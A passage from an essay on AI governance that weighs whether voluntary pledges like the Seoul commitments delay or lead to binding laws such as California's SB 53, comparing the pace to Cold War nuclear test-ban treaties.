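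A single text can also both delay binding rules and lead to them. In 2024 an opponent of SB 1047 could cite the Seoul promise as a sign that companies were already acting, and in 2025 legislators could write much the same promise into SB 53.

The cases show more clearly which clauses become law. Legislators have enacted definitions, as well as duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. These provisions cost companies little, and several developers were already publishing plans. Legislators have not enacted duties to keep a working off-switch, limits on capability or transfers of money, all of which would cost somebody a great deal.

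A supporter of the first account can answer that undemanding rules usually come first and stricter ones follow, as roughly happened in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. But the second agreement came 11 years after the first, and its limit did not take effect until 1990. That pace may be too slow for AI, since even Ege Erdil's cautious forecast includes a real chance of an intelligence explosion within three years.
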